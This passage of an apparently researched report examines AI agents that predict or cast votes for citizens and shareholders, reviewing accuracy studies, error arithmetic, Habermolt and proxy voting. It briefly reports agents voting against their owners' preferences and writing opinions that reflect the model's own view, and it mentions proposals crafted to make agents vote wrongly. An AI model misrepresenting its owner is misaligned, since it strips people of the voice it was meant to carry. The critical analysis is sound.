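Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always prefer proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always prefer those from Bolsonaro's. A party makes roughly this assumption when it claims a mandate for its whole programme. The researchers divided the choices into four groups, by the participant's leaning and whose proposal they had picked. They tested six models on each group, and the models were more accurate than the rule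 in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants picked one of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time, while every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The rule was more accurate in three comparisons, all involving left-wing participants who had picked one of Bolsonaro's proposals.

The rule gives no prediction when two proposals come from the same programme, but the models were still right about such pairs 65 to 77 per cent of the time, so they had learned something beyond left and right. Part of what they learned may just be that some proposals are popular with nearly everybody. Always picking the more popular proposal would have been a harder benchmark than a coin toss.

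The predictions also helped estimate what the whole group wanted. For each proposal, the researchers calculated the share of its pairings it won. They then measured how closely the shares in a small sample matched those among all 267 participants, using R², which is 100 per cent for a perfect match. A sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, gave an R² of around 30 per cent. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to around 75 per cent. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The predictions therefore helped most with the sample of 13, and most councils could survey more people than that.

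Some predictions also depended on which proposal came first. Before fine-tuning, the models always picked the first one. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon generally gave the same answer in both orders more than 70 per cent of the time. The other models did not, including LLaMA-2, which had the best accuracy. Human voters are also more likely to choose the first name on a ballot, but only slightly.

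These models are now several generations old. In 2024, Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full systems of augmented democracy. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), reprints the experiment with the same models and argues that an agent must represent a citizen's preferences accurately before it can extend that citizen's participation.

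### What a score should be compared with

A score of 77 per cent means little without a benchmark. Random guessing gets, on average, half of two-option questions right but only a fifth of five-option ones. If 90 per cent of people support free school meals, a model that predicts "yes" for everybody will be 90 per cent accurate without any information about individuals.

When researchers repeat a survey two weeks later, many participants change some of their answers because they reconsidered, misread the question or never had a firm view. Some studies therefore divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency on the retest. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a normalised score of 1.0 means the model matches a person's original answers as closely as the person's own retest answers do.

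A model's accuracy can exceed a person's retest consistency, though. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. If a model is right only 82 per cent of the time, her inconsistency doesn't explain all of its errors.

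### Interviews with a thousand Americans

The best results come from Park, Zou and colleagues, who published *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* in 2024 and have since rerun the study with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers had the model predict each person's answers to 150 survey questions, varying the information it received about them but always leaving out the answer it had to predict.

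| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The group's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details, including party and ideology, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over predicting the most common answer for everyone. The interview and survey together added 13.5 points to that baseline, about two-thirds of the gap between it and participants' own consistency. An open-weight model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 per cent.

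Normalised scores make these differences look smaller. The combined model scores 92 per cent (72.8 / 79.5), while giving everybody the most common answer scores 75 per cent. The study's original headline figure of 85 per cent was also normalised, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, so it did not mean that the model got 85 per cent of answers right. That figure was for interviews alone, for which the rerun gives 87 per cent. Two years of progress in language models seems to have added less than combining the interview with the survey, though the two versions may not have used exactly the same questions.

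Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. At that rate, paying everyone in a town of 50,000 adults would cost $3 million. A much shorter interview might be enough, because accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript.

The extra information did not help predict how participants behaved in games where they could share real money, cooperate or keep more for themselves. The combined model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 using demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the group average for everyone. The interviews may have recorded people's views of themselves more accurately than how they would act when generosity cost them money. That is a reason for caution in predicting a citizen's choices on bills that would raise their own taxes.

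Five of the study's authors have a financial interest in the technology. Three co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar firm. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the companies. They state that their results do not show that simulated people can or should replace real people.

### From familiar questions to new ones

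Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing such models, which they call digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. A language model then received most of a person's answers and predicted the rest, which came mainly from classic experiments in behavioural economics. The model scored 71.7 per cent, compared with 59.2 for random guessing and 81.7 for the participants themselves when they answered the same questions again. Dividing the model's score by the participants' gives a normalised score of 88 per cent.

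*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of people from the same panel. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or approve of hiring by algorithm. They also tested models that had less information, or none, about each person.

| Information about the person | Mostly classic experiments | New studies |
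|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 62.9% |
| None | – | 73.4% |
| Demographics only | – | 74.6% |
| Answers to hundreds of questions | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| Own retest | 81.7% | – |

Both studies give partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the model predicts 6, the score is 83 per cent, so even random guessing does quite well. In the new studies, a model with no personal information came within 1.4 points of a model that had each person's answers to over 500 questions. The advantage of having those answers over having only demographics was too small to distinguish from chance.

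Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between predicted and real answers across participants, because accuracy does not show whether a model can tell people apart. The correlation averaged 0.20 with the full information and 0.15 with demographics, and it was lower for political questions than for others. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on the best results from GPT-4.1.

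A high score on old questions can mislead because the model may have been trained on text about them. Peng and colleagues found that the models strongly reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. Models have a similar advantage on questions that pollsters ask constantly. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published their results with Verasight, a polling firm that has an interest in surveys of real people, but the pattern fits the academic evidence.

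Gaps in a person's profile also matter most on new issues. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. A question about a bill to change the licensing of water companies would usually fall into the remaining half, since few citizens mention water companies when describing their lives.

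Park's gain of 12 points over demographics is hard to reconcile with Peng's gain of almost nothing. The studies differ in scoring and models, but the questions are probably the main reason. Park's questions cover lasting attitudes to politics, religion and family, and the model could often use a person's answers on related subjects. Peng's questions range from luxury goods to online privacy. A preference agent would probably predict its owner's choices on abortion or immigration reasonably well if the owner had already discussed the subject, but do much worse on bank capital requirements.

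The Pew Research Center published another unfavourable test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly. A companion page, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the surveys exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Turning weak probabilities into whole votes has the same effect, as in the example of the silent residents whose predicted votes produced a landslide.

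### Agents that comment on a draft

Some preference agents would have to argue as well as vote. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models for this, using discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, participants wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. An AI mediator drafted a statement that it predicted the group would accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

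The researchers replaced only the participants' criticism with a model's. They gave the model the question, the person's opinion and the draft, and could add demographic details and what the person had written in other discussions. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people and their money out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model accepted the draft but warned that the tax should not be so severe that people leave, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

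Jarrett and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to copy a person's words if the group still reaches an equally good result for that person. The fine-tuned models did well by this standard. When their criticisms replaced those of one person or of everyone, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Models without fine-tuning did significantly worse. But another model predicted the agreement, and an AI rater made the other comparisons, so no participant judged whether the agent had represented them.

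A poor replacement can also meet this standard, because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing one person made little difference to the result. Similarly, an agent that always voted against its owner's wishes would pass in any election its owner's side was going to lose anyway. A group can reasonably judge a decision procedure by its results, but an individual who wants to be represented needs a test of the agent itself. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulation and do not propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

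### How individual errors change a collective result

An agent that is right about 75 per cent of yes-or-no bills would cast the wrong vote on one bill in four, or nearly 40 times a year if it voted on every measure that the US Congress passes. Defenders of such agents can reply that elected representatives also vote against their constituents' wishes. They can also reply that errors in opposite directions cancel out across a large population, though whether this happens depends on whose votes the model gets wrong.

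Let s be the true share of citizens who support a measure. The model mistakes a share m of the supporters for opponents and a share f of the opponents for supporters. Then:

predicted support = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Suppose 52 per cent of citizens support a measure. In the table below, the first model makes errors equally often in both directions, and the second misclassifies more supporters than opponents.

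| | m = 25%, f = 25% | m = 30%, f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters predicted correctly | 39% of citizens | 36.4% |
| Opponents predicted as supporters | 12% | 9.6% |
| **Predicted support** | **51%** | **46%** |
| Individual accuracy | 75% | 74.8% |

The models are almost equally accurate, but the measure passes with one and fails with the other. As with unrepresentative ratings, adding more people would not help.

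When both error rates equal e, the formula simplifies to:

predicted lead = true lead × (1 − 2e)

An error rate of 25 per cent halves every lead. In a large population this would not reverse a simple majority, but it could defeat a measure that needs a two-thirds majority, because true support of 80 per cent would appear as 65 per cent.

When the two error rates differ, a measure is predicted to win a majority only if its true support exceeds (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f). For the second model in the table, this threshold is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the two rates were swapped, a measure with just over 40 per cent support would pass. The threshold would have changed without a vote, and nobody could detect the change from the model's overall accuracy.

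Toubia and colleagues found a real error of this kind. About 45 per cent of their participants supported more deportations, but 74.1 per cent of the digital twins opposed them, so at most 26 per cent of the twins were in favour. Even if all of those twins matched real supporters, the model missed more than 40 per cent of the supporters. About 45 per cent of participants also refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death, but only 4 per cent of their twins did.

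### Whose choices the models predict best

Errors become unbalanced most easily when a model predicts some groups more accurately than others. In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the smaller number of conservatives in the data does not explain the difference. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for richer, better educated and politically moderate Americans. Smith reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

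These gaps affect how much each citizen's vote counts. If an agent is right with probability a, it adds an average of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 net votes to the side its owner supports. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time adds 0.6 of a vote, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time adds 0.4. The second owner has two-thirds of the first owner's influence, although each agent casts one vote.

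Suppose 55 conservatives support a measure and 45 liberals oppose it, and the agents vote as the person would for 70 per cent of the conservatives and 80 per cent of the liberals. The conservatives' agents cast 22 more votes for the measure than against it (55 × 0.4), but the liberals' agents cast 27 more against it than for it (45 × 0.6), so the measure fails by five votes.

Richer information can narrow these gaps. In the study by Park and colleagues, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone and 5.2 with interviews and surveys. The education gap fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points. The remaining gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered on the retest. These results are encouraging, but everyone in the study had agreed to a two-hour interview. A public system would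 have much less information about citizens who had no time for one or did not trust the interviewer.

### Synthetic voters in policy-making

A government could also use predicted citizens only for research, to test how the public might respond to a policy before adopting it. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that simulations of whole populations should inform serious decisions only under strict conditions. They worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. An accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services, but also plan deportations.

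Under their conditions, affected communities should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, check its results against their own experience, and be able to formally contest the interpretation. Officials should not treat predictions about marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, because the records used to check those predictions may reflect discrimination. The public record should show who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, and the body that commissioned it should not control its validation.

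Luo and colleagues would treat any conflict between the simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strict for forecasts of behaviour, since people can be wrong about how their neighbours will react to a new benefit. It is more reasonable for preferences, because what people say when asked is probably the best evidence of what they think. More broadly, they worry that officials who cannot examine a model's assumptions will defer to it, turning a political argument about who should get what into a technical one.

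The case for limited use is that simulation is cheap and its mistakes need not matter much at an early stage. Stanford University (2025) describes social scientists using simulated people to test assumptions, run pilot studies and estimate how many participants they will need. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) suggests that regulators with few resources could compare many options this way, provided that simulations "support, never replace, decision-makers". A council could run forty versions of a parking plan through a model, drop those that seem hopeless and ask residents about the best three. A wrong prediction might lead the council to drop a good plan, but it could not by itself put a bad one in place, because residents would still be consulted.

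Predictions can also make a real survey more precise. Suppose the model predicts 46 per cent support across the town. The council surveys a random sample of 400 residents and finds 52 per cent in favour, while the model's predictions for the same 400 average 46 per cent. The council can add the six-point difference to the model's figure for the town. This corrects the model's bias even if nobody knows its cause.

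How much precision this adds depends on r, the correlation between predicted and real answers. If the council gives the predictions the best possible weight, its survey becomes as precise as one with this many people:

equivalent sample = n / (1 − r²)

A survey of 400 residents would be as informative as one of about 417 without the model's predictions if the correlation were 0.20, the average Peng and colleagues found, and as informative as one of 533 if it were 0.5. The method is safe because it relies on real answers to the question at hand, but this also means the council would have to run a new survey for every bill.

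## How a personal agent votes when its owner is absent

A preference agent is meant to spare people a new survey for every bill. It learns about its owner once, or every so often, and then votes on each bill as it comes up.

### One vote from start to finish

Suppose Ines gets an agent after giving only two likes in the council's app. The council then proposes to charge for parking outside schools.

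The agent first has to find out what its owner thinks. It can interview her, but its choice of questions may influence her answers. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys's account of a website they built where AI agents speak for their users, gives the example of banning under-15s from social media. The same parent leans towards the ban when asked about children's mental health and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

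The agent can also infer its owner's values from existing material. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which one student skipped the questions and had a language model read the newsletters she followed, then write a "constitution" of her values. This saves time, but people also read writers they disagree with, so the constitution may include values the owner doesn't hold.

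The agent stores what it has learned, often as a text file that goes into the language model's prompt each time. Anything missing from the file can't affect the vote. If the file records that Ines likes cycle paths but not that her elderly father drives her children to school, the agent will probably support the parking charge.

When the council publishes the plan, the agent reads it alongside the file and forms a position, such as "yes, with 80 per cent confidence". It then has to decide whether to ask her. A simple rule would be to ask when:

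(1 − c) × L > k

Here c is the agent's confidence that it has Ines's vote right, L is how much a wrong vote would matter to her, and k is the burden of interrupting her. If answering takes her three minutes and she would give up 30 minutes to avoid a wrong vote on school parking, the agent should ask her when it is less than 90 per cent sure. If she would give up only five minutes to avoid a wrong vote on the council's rules for minute-taking, the agent should never ask, because any guess better than a coin toss is good enough.

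As with Schneier and Sanders's proxy, the rule fails if the agent is confidently wrong. The agent also needs to know L, and knowing how someone would vote on an issue doesn't reveal how much they care about it.

Finally, the agent votes and tells Ines what it did and why. If she objects, the vote needs correcting if there is still time, and the file needs correcting so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

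### Advice, approval and voting unless stopped

Agents can have different degrees of freedom to act on their position:

| Degree of autonomy | Who casts the vote | If the owner ignores the message |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The owner | No vote |
| Voting with approval | The agent, once the owner agrees | No vote |
| Voting unless stopped | The agent, after a waiting period | The agent's vote counts |

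An agent that only advises, or that needs approval before it votes, saves the owner some reading, but she still has to open its message. Only an agent that votes unless she stops it helps an owner who has no time at all, but this means counting votes that nobody has checked.

Suppose 1,000 people own agents that are right about their owner's vote three times out of four, and 100 owners read each message and correct any mistake. If the agents need approval, the council gets 100 votes, all of them correct. If the agents vote unless stopped, it gets 1,000 votes, about 225 of them wrong. The larger count may be better because the 100 attentive owners may not be typical of the rest. But, as with predicted votes, it can produce the wrong winner if the agents mostly misread owners on one side.

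Some American companies can now let shareholders have their votes cast automatically unless they intervene, without any use of AI. Hunter (2026) explains in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that small shareholders can give a standing instruction to vote with the board's recommendations at every meeting. In Goldman Sachs's version, they can still change a particular vote or leave the programme. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, cleared the first such programme, Exxon Mobil's, in September 2025, and cleared Goldman's and Tesla's a year later. Companies hope to raise turnout, which is about 30 per cent among individual investors, compared with 77 per cent among institutions.

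The effect of the extra votes depends on the default. In 2025, holders of about a quarter of Goldman's shares did not vote, and about a third of the votes cast opposed retention bonuses for two top executives. Out of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against and 25 were not voted. If standing instructions had cast all the unvoted shares in favour, then without anyone changing their mind, opposition would have fallen from about 33 to 25 per cent of the vote.

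The activist investor James McRitchie called this design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that investors should be able to give instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. A programme that allowed this would be much closer to a preference agent. SEC staff said in October 2026 that companies need not offer such alternatives, though a programme may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. Hunter reports that companies and shareholders made little use of these programmes in the 2026 voting season.

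### How Habermolt works

Low and Duys built Habermolt, a website where agents discuss public questions and settle on a shared statement while their owners are away. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

Each user chats with an agent, which saves whatever it considers worth keeping to a free-text memory. People who already run their own agent software can connect that instead. The user sets a "heartbeat", which is how often the agent looks through the open deliberations. If it judges its memory sufficient for one, it joins and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting the user. It is instructed to say that it has no clear position if the memory gives no clear signal. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them on the topic first.

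Agents can read one another's opinions and propose statements that the group might accept. Each agent then ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. The method compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other by majority wins. If no statement does, the method compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest win.

For example, suppose 100 agents prefer A to B by 70 to 30, B to C by 60 to 40, and C to A by 55 to 45. A beats C through B in a chain with a strength of 60, while C's direct win over A has a strength of only 55, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win over B has a strength of 70 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of only 55, so A wins the vote.

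The method follows majorities, so in the earlier street example it would choose full closure instead of Borda's compromise. Kahng and colleagues also proved that the family of rules it belongs to is vulnerable to prediction errors, which is a drawback when software guesses the rankings.

Agents can propose statements even after others have submitted rankings. The software puts a new statement in the middle of each existing ranking, recalculates the winner, and lets the agents move the statement at their next heartbeat. Until then, the result partly depends on placements that no agent chose.

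### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues had no record of what users would have said for themselves, so they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They used software to turn each text into a long list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Mean similarity |
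|---|---|---|
| From Habermolt's stored memory | 766 | 0.745 |
| By users' own agent software | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

Opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview were more alike than those written after one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of the agents had substantial memories of their users. Agents with longer memories tended to write slightly more similar opinions (rank correlation 0.15), though this may be because people with long profiles have more in common. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's own view of a topic rather than the agent's memories of its user.

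This is a reasonable suspicion, but we can't tell from similarity whether an opinion is faithful to its user. If everyone in a deliberation agrees, faithful opinions should be similar. And if the software shuffled the opinions so that each user got somebody else's, the average similarity would stay the same, but most users would be misrepresented.

The comparison also has only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users chose when to be interviewed. People who ask for an interview may hold more unusual views than those who leave everything to the agent. An interview also gives the agent the user's own phrases, so two opinions can differ in wording while taking the same position. A better test would assign interviews at random and then ask users which opinion they would sign.

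### Eight revisers among 91 users

Users can edit anything their agent has written, and Habermolt then recalculates the result. Each week it also emails each user about the recent action by their agent that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only eight had ever revised an opinion.

This figure does not show how often the agents were wrong, because it also depends on how many users noticed. Eight people could revise because the agents misrepresented nine users and nearly all of them noticed, or because the agents misrepresented 45 and most never looked. We also can't tell from users' silence whether they consented, which is a moral question as well as a statistical one.

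Low and Duys think people don't check because the deliberations change nothing. More users might well check a vote that affected their rent. Still, most small shareholders don't vote, even though they have money at stake.

Users made few corrections. In 15 written complaints, they mostly toned down claims, added considerations the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions probably caused some of these problems, because they forbid hedging and presenting both sides. This makes opinions clearer but can make a hesitant person sound certain.

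Complaints did not always change the agent's position. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

When a user corrects the agent's memory, only future contributions change. If an agent has stated in 20 deliberations that Ines supports parking charges, she has to find and edit each opinion herself, so the more active the agent is, the more she has to correct. Habermolt also does not record whether a user is correcting an error or has changed their mind. A public voting system would need to record this, because an agent's mistake is a much better reason to reopen a past vote than its owner's change of mind.

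### Wide agreement or enough detail to act on

A winning statement is of little use to a government if it is too vague to act on. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. For each agent, a judge saw its user's profile and opinion and chose between a method's statement and a baseline that a language model had written in one go from all the opinions.

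The judges also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 to 5. A general call for AI systems to be transparent would score 2. A rule requiring developers to publish documentation within 30 days of release, with annual independent audits, would score 4. The most informative results were:

| Method | Preferred to baseline: GPT judge | Preferred to baseline: Claude judge | Actionability: GPT judge | Actionability: Claude judge |
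|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt, with Schulze | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, with Bradley-Terry | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Single model call, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single model call, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict, because naming a deadline or a responsible body gives some people a reason to object. The GPT judge's results strongly support this, but the Claude judge's barely do, since it chose the specific statement almost as often as Habermolt's and rated it far more actionable. The size of the trade-off therefore depends heavily on the judge, and neither judge's ratings came from the users. Replacing the Schulze method with Bradley-Terry made little difference.

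Low and colleagues suggest that a platform could find a widely acceptable statement and then rewrite it to be more specific. A council that did this should hold a second vote, because someone who supports "safer streets around schools" may oppose a £5 parking charge.

### Checking agents against their owners' votes

Unlike Habermolt, the Stanford class had a record of how each owner had voted. Its thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the teachers would use their votes to test the agents. They then trained agents by talking to them, and the agents voted on the same proposals. On average, the agents matched their owners 62 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent for coin tosses. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

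Two agents got all ten votes right. If each of 30 agents had a 62 per cent chance on every vote, two or more perfect scores would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so some students probably trained their agents better than others. One of these two students had asked her agent for ten questions that it predicted she would find hard. The other had told his agent to challenge his answers. Both methods seem sensible, but two cases are weak evidence that they help.

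The next week, the class let the agents bargain over the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could buy or sell votes, while the students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two, which satisfied its owner. Another voted against all of its owner's preferences, and a third changed sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. Many agents paid others that already agreed with them.

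According to Free Systems, almost none of the agents had information about what their owners would fight for or trade away. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would bargain over real money. But it suggests that public trials should begin with plain voting, which requires less information about the owner than bargaining does.

### AI representatives for shareholders

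The law lets shareholders appoint a proxy to vote for them, and people who invest through a fund usually leave the voting to its manager. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces current American practice to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of managing them, to be done only for the members' benefit. The SEC adopted the same principle in a 2003 rule. Fund managers therefore act as trustees who vote in what they judge to be their clients' interest, without having to ask what each client wants.

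Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a preference agent that acts as a delegate instead. The agent would learn from background questions, policy questions and open-ended answers, then estimate the chance that its owner would support a proposal. The fund would combine the estimates by size of investment:

fund's support = sum over investors of (share of the fund × chance of support)

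Suppose three investors own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a fund, and their chances of supporting a proposal are 40, 90 and 80 per cent. Weighting each chance by the investor's share gives estimated support of 24 + 27 + 8 = 59 per cent. If the agents first round each chance to a yes or no, support is only 40 per cent. Fulay and colleagues leave open which method to use and whether the fund should split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority. Investors would receive a notice of each vote with the agent's reasons, and could correct the agent's understanding of their views.

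Their case rests partly on how few people use the existing options. When Vanguard, a large fund company, let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, only 2 per cent of those eligible did so. An agent could match an investor's views much more closely than a ready-made policy. But investors who don't choose from a short list may not complete an interview either.

Fulay and colleagues also hope that agents will eventually vote as their owners would if they had much more time and knowledge. Such an agent would be more like a trustee than a delegate. It would also be hard to test, because a vote that differed from its owner's actual vote could be either an error or an improvement. The proposal has not been tested in a real fund, and Fulay and colleagues call for pilots with fund managers.

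### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

JPMorgan, by contrast, built Proxy IQ for its own staff. In January 2026 the bank told clients that it would stop using proxy advisers for US companies. Proxy advisers are firms that research company votes and recommend how to cast them. Banking Dive reported that Proxy IQ would instead analyse the bank's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Private Banker International described the system as producing recommendations for portfolio managers, which fits the bank's own documents better than Fortune's (2026) account. Fortune wrote that the bank would "rely solely" on the AI platform, which could suggest that software now casts the votes.

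According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), the firm has not used outside advisers' research or data on US companies since 1 April 2026, except where conflicts of interest or regulations require it to delegate a vote. It uses AI to help assess company filings and summarise research, and its staff decide how to vote with support from an internal voting tool.

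J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) specify some votes in advance, but staff can override them. Staff consider other matters, including executive pay, case by case. Investment teams that disagree can vote their own clients' shares differently.

Proxy IQ is in use as an adviser that applies the bank's policy, and it does not model what each saver in a fund wants. The political scientist Andrew Hall built one system of each kind for Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, and the one that followed a proxy adviser's policy matched the adviser on over 90 per cent of 35 proposals. This isn't a controlled comparison with the students' 62 per cent, but it is probably easier for software to apply a written policy than to predict what a person wants when they have never written one.

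### Agents in DAOs

Many DAOs let members assign their voting power to another account, and the software that counts the votes does not check whether a person or a program controls that account. Members can therefore have an agent vote for them without waiting for a change in the law.

Hall mentions that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for DAOs, and Buterin has proposed personal agents for the same purpose. Neither plan has produced evidence yet about how faithfully such agents would vote. DAOs would be a good place to collect it, because most of their votes are public. A researcher could ask a random sample of members how they wanted to vote and compare their answers with how their agents voted.

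A DAO's rules can also make it impossible for an owner to stop an agent from voting. Many DAOs fix voting power when a vote opens, so a member who withdraws power from an agent during the vote affects only later votes. Unless the rules let members override a delegate, the owner can read the agent's report but can't change its vote. A DAO that wants agents to vote unless their owners stop them should check that its software lets owners do so.

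### What could apply to public votes

Most Habermolt users never revised an opinion, and most small investors ignore the votes they already have, so citizens would probably seldom check an agent's votes on fisheries. A city should test how well agents vote when nobody supervises them. It should also arrange fresh interviews before important votes, because agents that rely on stored memories may attribute much the same opinion to everyone.

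The accuracy figures are less useful. They come from thirty students and ten proposals about companies, and Proxy IQ was never meant to predict individuals. Shareholders also tend to want a good return and can sell their shares if they dislike a company's decisions, whereas residents of a town disagree about more and can't leave as easily.

Public decisions also need a closing date. Habermolt can recalculate its result whenever somebody edits an opinion, but a council that has started digging up a road can't easily undo its decision. If agents vote unless their owners stop them, the council would have to give owners time, perhaps two weeks, to see and change those votes before it counts them.

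Keeping the vote secret would be harder, because an agent that tells Ines how it voted gives her proof she could show to an employer or a vote buyer. Letting her change the vote privately until the deadline would make that proof less reliable, but the council would also have to keep her final vote secret from everyone else.

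## How outsiders can manipulate the ratings or the agent

An outsider can try to change the result by adding false ratings, influencing honest raters, or writing a proposal that makes preference agents vote the wrong way. None of these methods requires help from the council that runs the system or the company that supplies the model. They may also be cheaper than buying votes, because a vote buyer has to find sellers and pay each of them.

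### One false upvote

On many sites, people can see how others have voted before they vote themselves. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of this on a site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the experiment randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one early upvote, one early downvote, or no added vote.

The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other people's corrective upvotes cancelled out the extra downvotes they attracted. According to MIT News, ratings snowballed for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news.

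Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the false votes led more people to rate a comment, but there was little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect therefore came from people judging the same comment differently. The damage is hard to repair because deleting a false upvote would not remove the honest upvotes it had attracted. Checking identities would not remove these either, since they came from real people.

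Users of this site already tended to vote comments up, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. People also probably think harder about a bill than about a comment. Still, a council can easily avoid the problem by hiding the totals until voting closes.

Hiding earlier votes may have a drawback when people have to search through many suggestions. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (Celis, Krafft and Kobe, 2016) describes short simulated courses on programming and art with 1,211 paid online workers. Some workers wrote explanations of the answers to test questions. Others voted for the explanations they thought were good, with or without seeing earlier votes. A third group then studied the two top-voted explanations and took a test.

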